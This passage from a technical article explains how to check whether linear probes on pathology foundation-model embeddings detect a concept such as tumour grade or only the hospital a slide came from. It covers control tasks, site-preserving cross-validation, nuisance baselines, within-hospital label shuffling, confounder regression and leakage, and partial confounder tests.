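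Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from word identity, which is easier to read there, rather than from a better representation of grammar.

Pathology has no exact equivalent of a word that recurs in many sentences, and Belinkov says it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. The nearest substitute is probably to give each slide a random label, train the probe on some patches, and test it on other patches from the same slides. A probe that predicts the random labels well has enough capacity to memorise slides. This check is useful when embeddings have a thousand or more dimensions and the study has a few hundred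 patients.

Like shuffled labels, however, selectivity does not detect confounding, and it can even favour a confounded probe. In the two-coordinate example, the probe has two weights and a constant, far too few to memorise random labels for hundreds of slides, so its control accuracy would be about 50% whichever coordinate it relied on. The confounded probe would have a selectivity of 42 points (92 minus 50) and the clean probe 34 (84 minus 50).

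In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe can succeed by detecting features that merely correlate with the target. But they also recommend control tasks "to distinguish genuine decodability from spurious exploitation", and they treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity is reasonable evidence against memorisation, but it does not show that the probe is detecting the property rather than a hospital's stain.

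Barez and colleagues also advise using the simplest adequate probe and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. These steps are good practice, but they would not expose the confounded probe in the example, which is already as simple as a probe can be and would get the same score on every random split. To detect that a probe is reading the site, a control has to preserve the link between hospital and label. Suitable controls include a site-only baseline and shuffling labels within each hospital.

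### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can appear to detect a concept when none of its training images contain it. They used ResNet50, an image network trained on everyday photographs, and 148 kinds of object, including buildings, cars and horses. For each object, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

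They then ran this probe on more images without the object and collected 50 false positives, which they used as the "positive" examples for a second probe. The second "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any images labelled as containing a horse. They tested both probes on the same new images, half of which contained the object.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two concept vectors for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

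Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. For instance, images generated to match the "car" vector contained road and vegetation. Both became much less prominent after the researchers subtracted the part that the "car" vector shared with the false-positive vector.

The 74% shows that accuracy cannot establish what a probe detects, but it is weaker evidence about how much the ordinary probes relied on context. The first probe selected the second one's training images, so some similarity between their vectors was likely from the start. A false positive may also resemble the object. If a "dog" probe misclassifies other animals as dogs, a probe trained on those animals can recognise real dogs by their fur and eyes, without using the background.

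The same idea suggests a quick check for pathology, which is to compare each hospital's share of the probe's false positives with its share of the negative slides. In the two-coordinate example with *r* = 0.8, hospital A supplies only 10% of the low-grade slides but about 90% of those the probe misclassifies as high grade. The check could reveal such a mismatch, but a hospital with many borderline cases might also produce one, so a pathologist would need to look at the slides.

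### Measuring alignment with the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement to supplement ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they replaced with random scenes. The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little a probe's output changes when an image is flipped, made noisy, turned grey or given a new background.

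They compared several kinds of probe, repeating each experiment five times:

| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Difference between class averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
| Trained to match the outline, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |

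The ordinary probe's drop from 83% to 55% is more direct evidence that it relies on context than the experiment with false positives, because the object stayed and its surroundings changed. Some of the drop may have come from the unnatural images created by pasting a cut-out object onto a random scene, since even the probes trained on outlines barely exceeded 60%. The segmentation scores are hard to judge without knowing how much of each image the object filled, which could be as little as 1%.

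Robustness scores are better for comparing probes than for showing that any one probe is robust. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ordinary probe scored 0.98 for the change to grey and 0.94 for a new background. But in a space with many thousands of dimensions, even a random direction would score close to 1, because it is almost perpendicular to most changes.

The probes detected more than context. When the researchers moved the network's activations along the "dog" vector, its predictions for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. The vectors appear to mix the object with its usual surroundings, much as the probe in the two-coordinate example mixes grade with hospital.

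More training images did improve the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers in this study, which is compatible with the limit described earlier. The researchers tested training sets of 10 to 250 images per class, few enough for random error to matter, and a larger sample contains more counterexamples, such as horses away from pasture. Adding images brings the probe closer to the best probe for that collection, but the best probe may still use the pasture.

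The results come from one network, mostly from one layer, and from objects with clear outlines. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable in the training data because the activations had far more dimensions than there were images. Pathology embeddings also often have far more dimensions than there are images, so the basic warning probably applies to them, although the percentages do not.

The proposed measurements transfer less well to stained tissue. A researcher can replace the background behind a horse, but a stain also colours the tumour itself, so a probe that detects the stain could still get an excellent segmentation score. A high grade or a mutation may also have no outline to draw.

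### Weights and patterns

An auditor might inspect a probe's weights, instead of testing it on new images, to find which parts of the embedding carry the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can mislead. The paper is about brain recordings, but the same mathematics applies to linear probes.

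A linear probe is a backward model, which calculates the concept from the measurements, and its weights form a filter. A forward model describes how the measurements change when the concept changes, and its coefficients form a pattern. A filter has to suppress noise as well as extract signal, so it may give a large weight to a measurement that contains no signal.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. One measurement is the signal plus a disturbance, *x*₁ = *s* + *d*, where *s* now stands for the signal. The other is the disturbance alone, *x*₂ = *d*. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal weights are 1 and -1. If importance is judged by weight size, *x*₂ looks as important as *x*₁, although it has no relation to the signal. A measurement like *x*₂ is called a suppressor. *Scrutinizing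 XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows that a suppressor's weight can even exceed that of the informative measurement. It mentions a medical case in which a model subtracts each sex's normal level of a disease marker.

Similarly, a probe for grade might put substantial weight on a stain-related coordinate to correct for a dark stain, which would make it more accurate across hospitals. The sign and size of a weight on a site-related coordinate are therefore not enough to determine whether the probe is using a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that explanation methods that assign importance to suppressors cannot answer questions about confounding, because they do not distinguish features associated with the target from features that are not.

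Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. Brain researchers still use this conversion, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to concept vectors. For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern vector is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings.

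Testing which vector was more accurate required knowing the concept's true direction. The experiments therefore used concepts that could be added to or removed from an image, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion or extra brightness in a hand X-ray. The difference between the embeddings of an image with the concept and the same image without it gave the true direction. In the image network VGG16, pattern vectors were closer to this direction than classifier weights in all 13 layers tested, on three datasets. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so the choice depends on whether the purpose is to detect a concept or to find its direction.

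This advantage depends on what else differs between the two groups of images. Pahde and colleagues define a distractor as information unrelated to the concept label. Averaging removes distractors because they are about equally common in both groups. It keeps information about the site if the site is correlated with the label, because that information is then not a distractor.

In the two-coordinate example, the pattern vector points along the difference between the class averages, which is proportional to (*a*, *b*·*r*), or (1, 2.4). The least-squares probe had weights of (1, 0.57), so the pattern vector gives the site over four times as much weight relative to the concept. This is because the pattern vector isn't divided by the variance within each class, which reduced the site's weight in the probe. Used as a probe, the pattern vector would be 90% accurate on the same mix and 50% accurate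 with balanced sites, no better than guessing.

The pattern correctly describes how high-grade and low-grade slides in the collection differ on average, but it is not the direction of grade, which in this example is (1, 0). In the *Probing the Probes* comparison, too, the difference between class averages had the lowest hard accuracy of the probes in the table. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that this probe did not become more accurate with more training images, probably because a few counterexamples hardly change an average.

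In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that, in photographs of celebrities, pattern vectors for features that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, point in similar directions. Adding "necktie" to a generated face could therefore also add a moustache. When they retrained the vectors with a penalty for not being perpendicular to one another, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and their AUROC for detecting the concepts stayed largely the same.

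The method requires labels for the unwanted concept, which TCGA's barcodes could supply for the site. It also assumes that the true directions are perpendicular, which may not be true if, for example, a dark stain and a high grade both make nuclei look darker. The correction can go wrong even when they are perpendicular, as in the two-coordinate example, where the pattern vectors for grade and site have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Removing the part of the grade vector that lies along the site vector raises its accuracy with balanced sites from 50% to 77%, still below the 84% for grade alone. The site vector comes from the same slides, so it also contains some of the grade direction, and the corrected vector therefore has a negative weight on the site.

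## Splitting the data by hospital and testing the probe against the site

A linear probe gives weight to the site when the site affects the embedding and is correlated with the concept. An auditor can measure the correlation before training anything by counting the slides with each label at each hospital.

### Tabulating the concept by hospital

The table needs one row per hospital and one column per value of the concept. If a hospital supplied only high-grade tumours, the auditor can't compare grades within that hospital. If nearly all the slides come from hospitals that supplied only one grade, no statistical control can separate grade from site, and the auditor needs different data.

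Howard and colleagues made this comparison for six TCGA cancers with a chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if a label were equally common at every hospital. They left out hospitals with fewer than 20 slides, where chance alone can produce an unusual mix, and corrected for the number of tests. Besides the differences in stage, ancestry and survival described earlier, they found that human papillomavirus infection varied by hospital in head and neck cancer, as did ALK fusion, a gene rearrangement, in both types of lung cancer. A significant result doesn't show how large a difference is, because in a big collection even a small one can be significant. A more useful measure is how well the hospital alone predicts the label, as in the pneumonia study.

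The data have to be split by hospital, and TCGA's site codes are an unreliable way to identify hospitals. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026), all 54 source names in one test set also appear in the development set, but only one of the test set's 92 site codes does. Someone who compared only the codes would wrongly conclude that the two sets came from almost entirely different hospitals.

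Hospital names also need cleaning, because a hospital listed under two names can end up in both the training and the test set. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, merged "MSKCC" with Memorial Sloan Kettering but counted "Emory University" and "Emory University - Winship Cancer Institute" as two institutions, and they acknowledge that other duplicates may remain.

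A further column should record how each hospital determined the label. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, lists several ways to test for microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. They include antibody staining, sequencing and PCR, a technique that copies DNA. These methods sometimes disagree, so if hospitals used different ones, part of the variation between hospitals comes from the labels rather than the tumours.

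### Recognising the hospital from the slide

Howard and colleagues also tested whether the image identifies the hospital, training a network for each of their six cancers. Its average AUROC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 in squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. A network that used only clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the image network's success.

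Stain normalisation, which recolours slides to look alike, lowered the scores only modestly. The average stayed above 0.850 for every cancer with every technique, including two that converted the slides to greyscale. The group also tested normalisation on the artificial colour shift in its single-hospital experiment at Pittsburgh. With the shift on all 23 target slides, a greyscale method lowered the AUROC the most, from 1.00 to 0.934. The shift had changed brightness as well as hue, and greyscale images still show brightness.

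Measurements of the images suggest that differences in texture between hospitals also survive normalisation. Some colour statistics differed less after it, but measures of texture, which describe how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related, still differed more than any colour statistic. The group warns against equalising texture too, because it also reflects the tumour's biology.

Dawood, Keller and Minhas (2023), in *Do Tissue Source Sites Leave Identifiable Signatures in Whole Slide Images*, clustered slides and trained models to predict the source site, and found that stain normalisation did not significantly reduce the differences between sites. This study and the earlier one disagree about whether normalisation helps a little or not at all, but in both, most of the signature remains. Section thickness, the scanner, file compression and stain differences that normalisation missed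 could all contribute to it.

A network can also encode the hospital without being trained to recognise it. Dehkharghanian and colleagues computed embeddings of 8,579 TCGA slides with two networks of the same design. DenseNet121 had been trained only on everyday photographs, while KimiaNet had also been trained on TCGA slides to distinguish 30 cancer types. They then trained a small classifier on each set of embeddings to identify the institution. Among the 24 institutions that each supplied more than 1% of the slides, accuracy was 70% with DenseNet121 and 86% with KimiaNet. For the smaller institutions, it was 53% and 75% respectively.

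The group concludes that KimiaNet exploited hospital patterns to classify cancers. Those patterns could have helped, since 57 of the 141 institutions supplied only one cancer type. KimiaNet's embeddings were also better for identifying the institution within a single cancer type, by 14 percentage points on average, so its ability to tell cancers apart doesn't explain the advantage. But training on slides could improve how a network encodes all kinds of fine detail, including stain, whether or not the detail helps with diagnosis. The experiment shows that the site is easier to decode from KimiaNet's embeddings, but it doesn't show that KimiaNet uses the site to classify cancers.

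The site clearly matters for one application, image search, which finds the slides whose embeddings are closest to that of a query slide. The group searched 40 prostate cancer slides, ten of them from the University of Pittsburgh, and retrieved the five nearest neighbours of each Pittsburgh slide. Of these 50 results, 43 also came from Pittsburgh, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The problem persists in newer models. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) reports that a linear probe can identify the source site from the embeddings of every pathology foundation model tested.

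### Building folds that keep each hospital together

Researchers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They divide the patients into parts called folds, train on all the folds but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. If they assign patients at random, most hospitals end up in both the training and test sets, so a probe can score higher by linking a hospital's stain to a diagnosis. Preserved-site cross-validation puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold, so the probe is never tested on a hospital it was trained on.

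Assigning whole hospitals at random could leave one fold with most of the high-grade tumours. Howard and colleagues therefore choose the assignment that keeps the labels as balanced as possible. Let *n*(*s*, *f*) be the number of patients with label *f* at site *s*, and *N*(*f*) the total with that label. Let *m*(*s*, *c*) be 1 if site *s* is in fold *c* and 0 otherwise. With *k* folds, perfect balance would put *N*(*f*)/*k* patients with each label in every fold. The method minimises

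error = Σ over *f* and *c* of [ Σ over *s* of *m*(*s*, *c*)·*n*(*s*, *f*) - *N*(*f*)/*k* ]²

while requiring each site to be in exactly one fold. Minimising a sum of squares under linear constraints like this one is called quadratic programming, and standard software can do it.

Suppose six hospitals supply 90 high-grade and 90 low-grade tumours, and the auditor wants three folds with 30 of each:

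| Hospital | High grade | Low grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 20 |
| E | 18 | 12 |
| F | 12 | 18 |

Pairing A with B, C with D and E with F gives every fold exactly 30 high-grade and 30 low-grade tumours, so the error is zero. Pairing A with C and B with D gives one fold 45 high-grade and 15 low-grade tumours and another the reverse, so the error is 900. Even when each fold is balanced as a whole, hospital A's tumours are still mostly high grade. A probe can still learn the shortcut from them, but recognising hospital A doesn't help it classify test slides from E and F.

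For 32 of the 58 features that Howard and colleagues studied, the method balanced the folds as well as ordinary cross-validation did. Seven features, all in colorectal cancer, had a fold in which the count for some label was off by more than ten patients. For MSI, one fold contained over three-quarters of the patients because a single organisation had supplied most of the samples with a known result. An auditor should publish the make-up of the folds along with the scores.

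### What disappears when the hospitals are new

Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict the 58 features under both schemes. Keeping each hospital's data together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, with changes for individual features ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features detectable with ordinary folds, 51 scored lower and 20 were no longer detectable.

| Feature | Cancer | AUROC, ordinary folds | AUROC, preserved sites |
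|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous cell lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *RNF43* mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| *PIK3R1* mutation | Squamous cell lung | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| *ALK* fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Progression within three years | Squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
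| Mucinous type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Many other features were still detectable when the data were split by hospital. Performance fell only slightly for oestrogen and progesterone receptor status in breast cancer, the distinction between lobular and ductal breast cancer, and grade in kidney cancer. It did not differ for HER2 status in breast cancer or grade in head and neck cancer. Most of the mutations tested were also still detectable, including *TP53* in three cancers and *BRAF* in colorectal cancer, and so was MSI, despite its badly unbalanced folds. On the whole, splitting by hospital removed the signal for features that follow a hospital's location or patient mix, but not for features that pathologists can see or that have a known effect on tissue.

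Ancestry in breast cancer is the clearest case of a shortcut. Most of the breast cancer patients from the University of Chicago were of African ancestry. Networks trained with ordinary folds, which included Chicago slides, wrongly assigned African ancestry to Chicago's European-ancestry patients more often than networks that had never seen a Chicago slide. This fits the idea that the networks trained on Chicago slides had learned the hospital's stain. But the comparison includes only three patients of European ancestry, and the significance test treated 2,206 tiles from 20 patients as independent.

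The evidence about the mutations is weaker. AUROCs such as 0.386 are worse than chance, which could mean that the networks relied on a cue whose link to the mutation reverses at new hospitals. They could also be noise, since the group notes that some of these mutations are rare. The group chose one-sided significance tests after seeing that most scores fell, which makes a fall easier to call significant but doesn't change the AUROCs.

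A lower score under preserved-site cross-validation has two possible causes. The network may have lost a shortcut, or it may detect the biology well enough in familiar slides but fail when the stain is new. Both are problems for a hospital that wants to use the model, but only a shortcut undermines the claim that the concept is decodable. Calculating the AUROC separately for each hospital's patients under the ordinary folds can distinguish the two. If it stays high, the tissue carries the signal and the problem is transferring it to new hospitals.

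Without stain normalisation, 35.7% of detectable features disappeared. With it, between 17.5% and 26.8% did, depending on the method, so normalisation may be worth using even though networks can still identify the hospital afterwards. These percentages don't all refer to the same features, because the method affected which features were detectable with ordinary folds.

Howard and colleagues warn that preserved-site cross-validation can erase a true association if it exists at only one site. For example, if nearly all the patients with a rare tumour type attend one specialist hospital, holding that hospital out of training leaves almost no examples of the tumour to learn from. A score near 0.5 then means only that the dataset can't show whether the tissue holds a signal.

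The method can also miss a shortcut. If two hospitals use the same scanner and both receive advanced cases, a probe can learn the link between scanner and stage at one and use it to score well at the other. Sites within TCGA may share other features that a hospital outside it lacks, so the group still regards testing on an outside collection as the gold standard.

### When one biomarker stands in for another

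Splitting the data by hospital does not remove confounders that are part of the disease. For example, *BRAF* mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), so a model may predict the mutation by recognising MSI. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 analysis, led by Muhammad Dawood, of more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. When the researchers tested models within subgroups, such as only MSI-positive tumours, accuracy fell substantially. For some tasks, tumour grade alone predicted biomarkers with about 75% accuracy, compared with just over 80% for the AI systems.

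This could explain why *BRAF* could still be predicted when Howard and colleagues split the data by hospital. The link between *BRAF* and MSI is biological and holds at new hospitals, so a network that detected only MSI would still pass that test. Its predictions may be useful for screening, but a concept vector called "*BRAF* mutation" would be mislabelled, because it would mostly represent MSI.

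Some decline within subgroups is normal even for a model that detects the mutation. Each subgroup has fewer patients and leaves out the easiest comparisons, which are between tumours that differ in both mutation status and subgroup. The subgroup score should therefore have a confidence interval, and whether it is above 0.5 is more informative than how far it declined.

A similar doubt applies to more ambitious targets, such as drug sensitivity. Dawood, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Cancer drug sensitivity prediction from routine histology images*, trained a network on slides from 551 TCGA breast cancer patients to predict their sensitivity to 427 compounds. The sensitivities it was trained to predict were estimates that an earlier method had made from gene activity. For 186 compounds, the network's predictions correlated significantly with those estimates. The predictions also correlated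 with the tumour's grade and receptor status, and the group treats this as support for the model, since doctors already choose drugs partly by receptor status. But a network that recognised only grade and receptor status would produce the same correlations. The group checked its results by leaving sites out, which can't detect this problem. To detect it, the group could predict drug sensitivity from grade and receptor status alone, then measure how much adding the slides improves the predictions.

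### Baselines without the concept

To test whether the site explains the probe's score, the probe can also be compared with a nuisance baseline, a classifier that uses only information the auditor regards as irrelevant to the concept. The simplest baseline gives each test slide a score equal to the rate of high-grade tumours among the training slides from the same hospital. Others can add the scanner, compression level and year, or simple image measurements such as the average red, green and blue values. If the probe on the full embedding scores 0.82 and the baseline scores 0.80, the probe's score is not evidence that it detects grade.

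The comparison between the probe and a site-only baseline has to use ordinary folds, in which the same hospitals appear in the training and test data. This baseline predicts a label from how common it is at each hospital, and preserved-site cross-validation tests it only on hospitals missing from the training data. The baseline can then do no better than chance, so even a weak probe would look good by comparison.

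A small gap between the two scores doesn't show that the probe relies on the site. Grade and hospital may each predict the same patients' labels, so a probe that uses only tissue could match a baseline that uses only the hospital. Training a third classifier on the nuisance information and the embedding together is more informative, since any improvement over the baseline must come from something in the embedding that the baseline lacked. In the hip fracture study, adding the image did not improve on the baseline. When the combined score does improve, the reason may still be an unrecorded nuisance variable.

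*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows that subtracting a baseline can also give a result too noisy to trust. The study used probes to test whether language models had encountered benchmark questions in training. It measured how well a probe separated the suspect questions from comparison questions, then subtracted the separation that differences in wording would allow. Across new random splits, the standard deviation of this baseline was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the probe's result under chance alone. Including this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. In pathology, where a few large hospitals may determine the baseline, an auditor should recalculate it on many splits and include the variation in the final confidence interval.

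### Comparing patients from the same hospital

Training and testing a probe at one hospital removes differences between hospitals but leaves a small sample. The University of Pittsburgh, the largest contributor of breast cancers to TCGA, supplied 115 tumours with the oestrogen receptor and 23 without it. With so few negatives, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. A good score also applies only to that hospital, and a change of scanner or stain there could still explain it. Repeating the analysis at several hospitals helps with both problems. If concept vectors from separate hospitals point in similar directions, a local artefact is a less likely explanation.

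In leave-one-site-out testing, the probe trains on every hospital but one and is tested on the one left out. This is preserved-site cross-validation with a single hospital in each test fold. Its advantage is that the AUROC compares only patients from the same hospital. When a test fold contains several hospitals, a probe can still rank patients partly by hospital if one test hospital happens to resemble a training hospital with many high-grade cases.

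Few TCGA sites are large enough to test a probe within a single hospital. In Dehkharghanian and colleagues' collection, 117 institutions together contributed about a quarter of the slides, an average of fewer than 20 each across all cancers. An AUROC from one of these institutions would be unreliable, and it cannot be computed where every patient has the same label. One option is to compare high-grade patients only with low-grade patients from the same hospital, then pool these comparisons across hospitals and count how often the high-grade patient scores higher.

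Matched sampling keeps several hospitals in the training set but removes the correlation between hospital and label. For each high-grade slide, the auditor selects a low-grade slide from the same hospital, then discards the unmatched slides. If one hospital has 80 high-grade and 20 low-grade slides and another has the reverse, this leaves 20 pairs from each, or 80 slides out of 200. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same loss of data in predicting muscle strength from brain scans. Matching men and women on strength would discard many of the strongest and weakest people, which would reduce statistical power and narrow the range over which the model applies.

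Repeating slides from the smaller group avoids the waste, but the copies add no information, and all copies of a slide must stay in the same fold. Matching can also change how hard the task is. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) note in *Confound-leakage* that matching can falsely raise the test score by removing patients who are hard to classify. Equal numbers also don't guarantee equally difficult cases, as the four-slide example in the previous section showed.

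### Shuffling labels within each hospital

A restricted permutation preserves the link between labels and hospitals, unlike the ordinary shuffling described earlier. The auditor shuffles the labels only among patients of the same hospital, trains a new probe, records its score and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Each hospital keeps its share of high-grade tumours, but within a hospital the labels are no longer related to the patients' tissue.

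The shuffled scores show how well a probe can do from the site alone. In the earlier example of two hospitals with 80% and 20% high-grade tumours, that score would be an AUROC of about 0.80. The real score must exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones before the auditor can say the embedding contains information about grade within hospitals.

Retraining the probe after each shuffle is important. Braun found that keeping the fitted probe and only resampling the test items gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% when the probe was retrained.

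Passing the test shows that some signal exists within hospitals, but the probe may still rely mostly on the site. In the two-coordinate example with a correlation of 0.8, the probe would be about 90% accurate with the shuffled labels and 92% accurate with the real ones. With enough slides, that difference is highly significant, yet the same probe does far worse when the hospitals are balanced. The auditor should report the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

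Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, recommend restricted permutations for another purpose, to measure how much bias each candidate confounder introduces before deciding what to adjust for. They object to the common practice of adjusting for every recorded variable as a precaution. In pathology, adjusting for tumour stage while testing for grade would discard real biology, because the disease itself links the two.

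### Regressing the hospital out

Confounder regression changes the embeddings instead of the sample. The auditor predicts each number in the embedding from the confounder, then subtracts the prediction and keeps the remainder, called the residual. When the confounder is the hospital, this means subtracting each hospital's average embedding from the embeddings of its slides.

The hospital averages must come from the training slides only, or information about the test slides leaks into the training data. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain responds to familiar names, followed this rule by fitting a regression for name length on each training set, then using it to calculate residuals for both the training and the test data. Using hospital averages this way conflicts with preserved-site cross-validation, because a hospital outside the training set has no average to subtract. Subtracting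 the average of the new hospital's own slides is possible, but it also removes whatever is typical of that hospital's patients.

Regression has this second effect at familiar hospitals too. If hospital A treats mostly high-grade tumours, its average embedding partly reflects high grade, and subtracting it makes A's tumours look lower-grade than they are. In the two-coordinate example, subtraction removes the site signal completely, but a probe trained and tested on the residuals is only 62% accurate on the original mix of patients, whereas the grade coordinate alone would give 84%. The probe's weights are still right, because they ignore the site coordinate, and applying them to the original embeddings gives 84% again. An auditor can therefore train the probe on the residuals and test it on the original embeddings. With real embeddings, subtracting the average may not remove all of the site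 signal, because a hospital's stain may also change the variation between its slides.

Regressing out a confounder can even add information about it. Suppose a feature can only be 0 or 1, and its average is 0.30 at hospital A and 0.31 at hospital B. Subtracting each hospital's average leaves values of -0.30 and 0.70 at A, and -0.31 and 0.69 at B. The feature carried almost no information about the hospital before the correction, but now its value always identifies the hospital. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of cut-offs, can use this difference, but a linear probe can't, because the residuals average zero at both hospitals.

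Hamdan and colleagues call this confound-leakage and found it in medical data. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech recordings of 126 people. The AUROC was 0.71. It rose to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they regressed out only the depression score. They then shuffled the speech features among the participants, which destroyed any real connection with the diagnosis, and regressed out depression again. The AUROC was still 0.84, so most of the apparent gain came from the depression scores. In this case the features were continuous, and the leak came from their skewed distributions.

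An increase in performance after regression isn't always leakage, since removing a confounder can also uncover a signal that it had masked. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education and attributes the improvement to leakage, but a small improvement alone fits either explanation. The shuffled-feature check can help decide between them. If features that are shuffled and then corrected predict the label better than chance, the correction has leaked. A chance-level result doesn't rule out leakage, because the check missed a leak that Hamdan and colleagues had built into one of their simulations.

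They found no leakage with linear models, so a linear probe is probably safe from this problem. The danger is greater for the small neural networks that researchers often train on embeddings. Features that are exactly zero for many images need particular care, because subtraction turns the zeros into a different constant for each hospital. This applies to sparse autoencoder features, which are zero for most images.

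An auditor can easily test whether a correction worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares regression with two forms of matching as ways to correct for sex and recruitment site. For each method, the researchers predicted alcohol misuse from the brain scans, each confounder from the scans, and alcohol misuse from each confounder. If regression worked, the scans should no longer predict the site. Successful matching should instead stop the site from predicting alcohol misuse, though the scans may still predict the site. In pathology, the classifier used to predict the site should be nonlinear, because subtracting each site's average makes a linear classifier fail even if other traces of the hospital remain.

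### Testing the probe's output for dependence on the site

An auditor who has only a finished probe's scores and cannot retrain it can check whether the scores still depend on the hospital among patients with the same label. A correlation between score and hospital across all patients is not enough to show that the probe is detecting the hospital. If hospital A has more high-grade tumours, even a perfect probe will give its patients higher scores on average.

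*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduces a test for this, the partial confounder test, which needs only each patient's label, score and confounder. The test shuffles the confounder while preserving its relationship with the label. For a concept with two values, such as high or low grade, this is close to shuffling the hospital names separately within each grade. If the real hospital names explain more of the variation in scores than nearly all the shuffled versions do, the scores depend on the hospital beyond what the labels account for.

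In simulations with 1,000 cases, the test nearly always detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 cases, the confounder had to explain about 12% for the test to detect it at least three-quarters of the time. A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a probe is unconfounded.

Spisak's companion method, the full confounder test, tests the null hypothesis that the confounder entirely explains the predictions. As *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* explains, a small p-value in the partial test indicates bias, while a small p-value in the full test indicates that the model uses something besides the confounder. A probe can easily produce both results, as the one in the two-coordinate example would.

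Spisak applied the partial test to brain scans of 866 people, 402 of them with autism, from many imaging centres. The centre explained only 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in a linear classifier's predictions, more than the 12.6% explained by diagnosis. So a probe can still depend on the site even when the correlation in the auditor's first table is weak.

When the same data were corrected by regression, the centre explained 0.4% of the variation in the predictions, and the test found no bias. After ComBat, a widely used batch correction, the centre still explained 5%, and the bias remained significant (p = 0.009). After either correction, the diagnosis explained about 17% to 18% of the variation, more than before. Since the classifier was linear, the more likely reason is that removing differences between centres made the signs of autism easier to detect.

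A partial test can be significant even if the probe responds only to tissue, and not to stain or scanner. "High grade" covers a range of tumours, and those at a referral centre may be more advanced than those at a local hospital. The probe would then give the referral centre's patients higher scores, even among patients with the same label. If one pathologist regraded slides from both hospitals on a finer scale, without knowing their origin, the new grades would show whether the tumours differ.

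## Measuring how strongly a model's embeddings encode the site

The checks described so far test one probe for one concept, so an auditor has to repeat them for every new label. In the two-coordinate example, *a* was how strongly the model encoded grade and *b* how strongly it encoded the site. Since 2025, researchers have developed scores that compare these two strengths without training a concept probe, by checking which images a model places close together.

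### Four types of neighbour

Suppose a patch shows high-grade tumour and comes from hospital A. The auditor ranks the other patches by how far their embeddings are from this one, usually by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Each neighbour belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Biology | Site | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | Same | Same | High grade, hospital A |
| SO | Same | Other | High grade, hospital B |
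| OS | Other | Same | Low grade, hospital A |
| OO | Other | Other | Low grade, hospital B |

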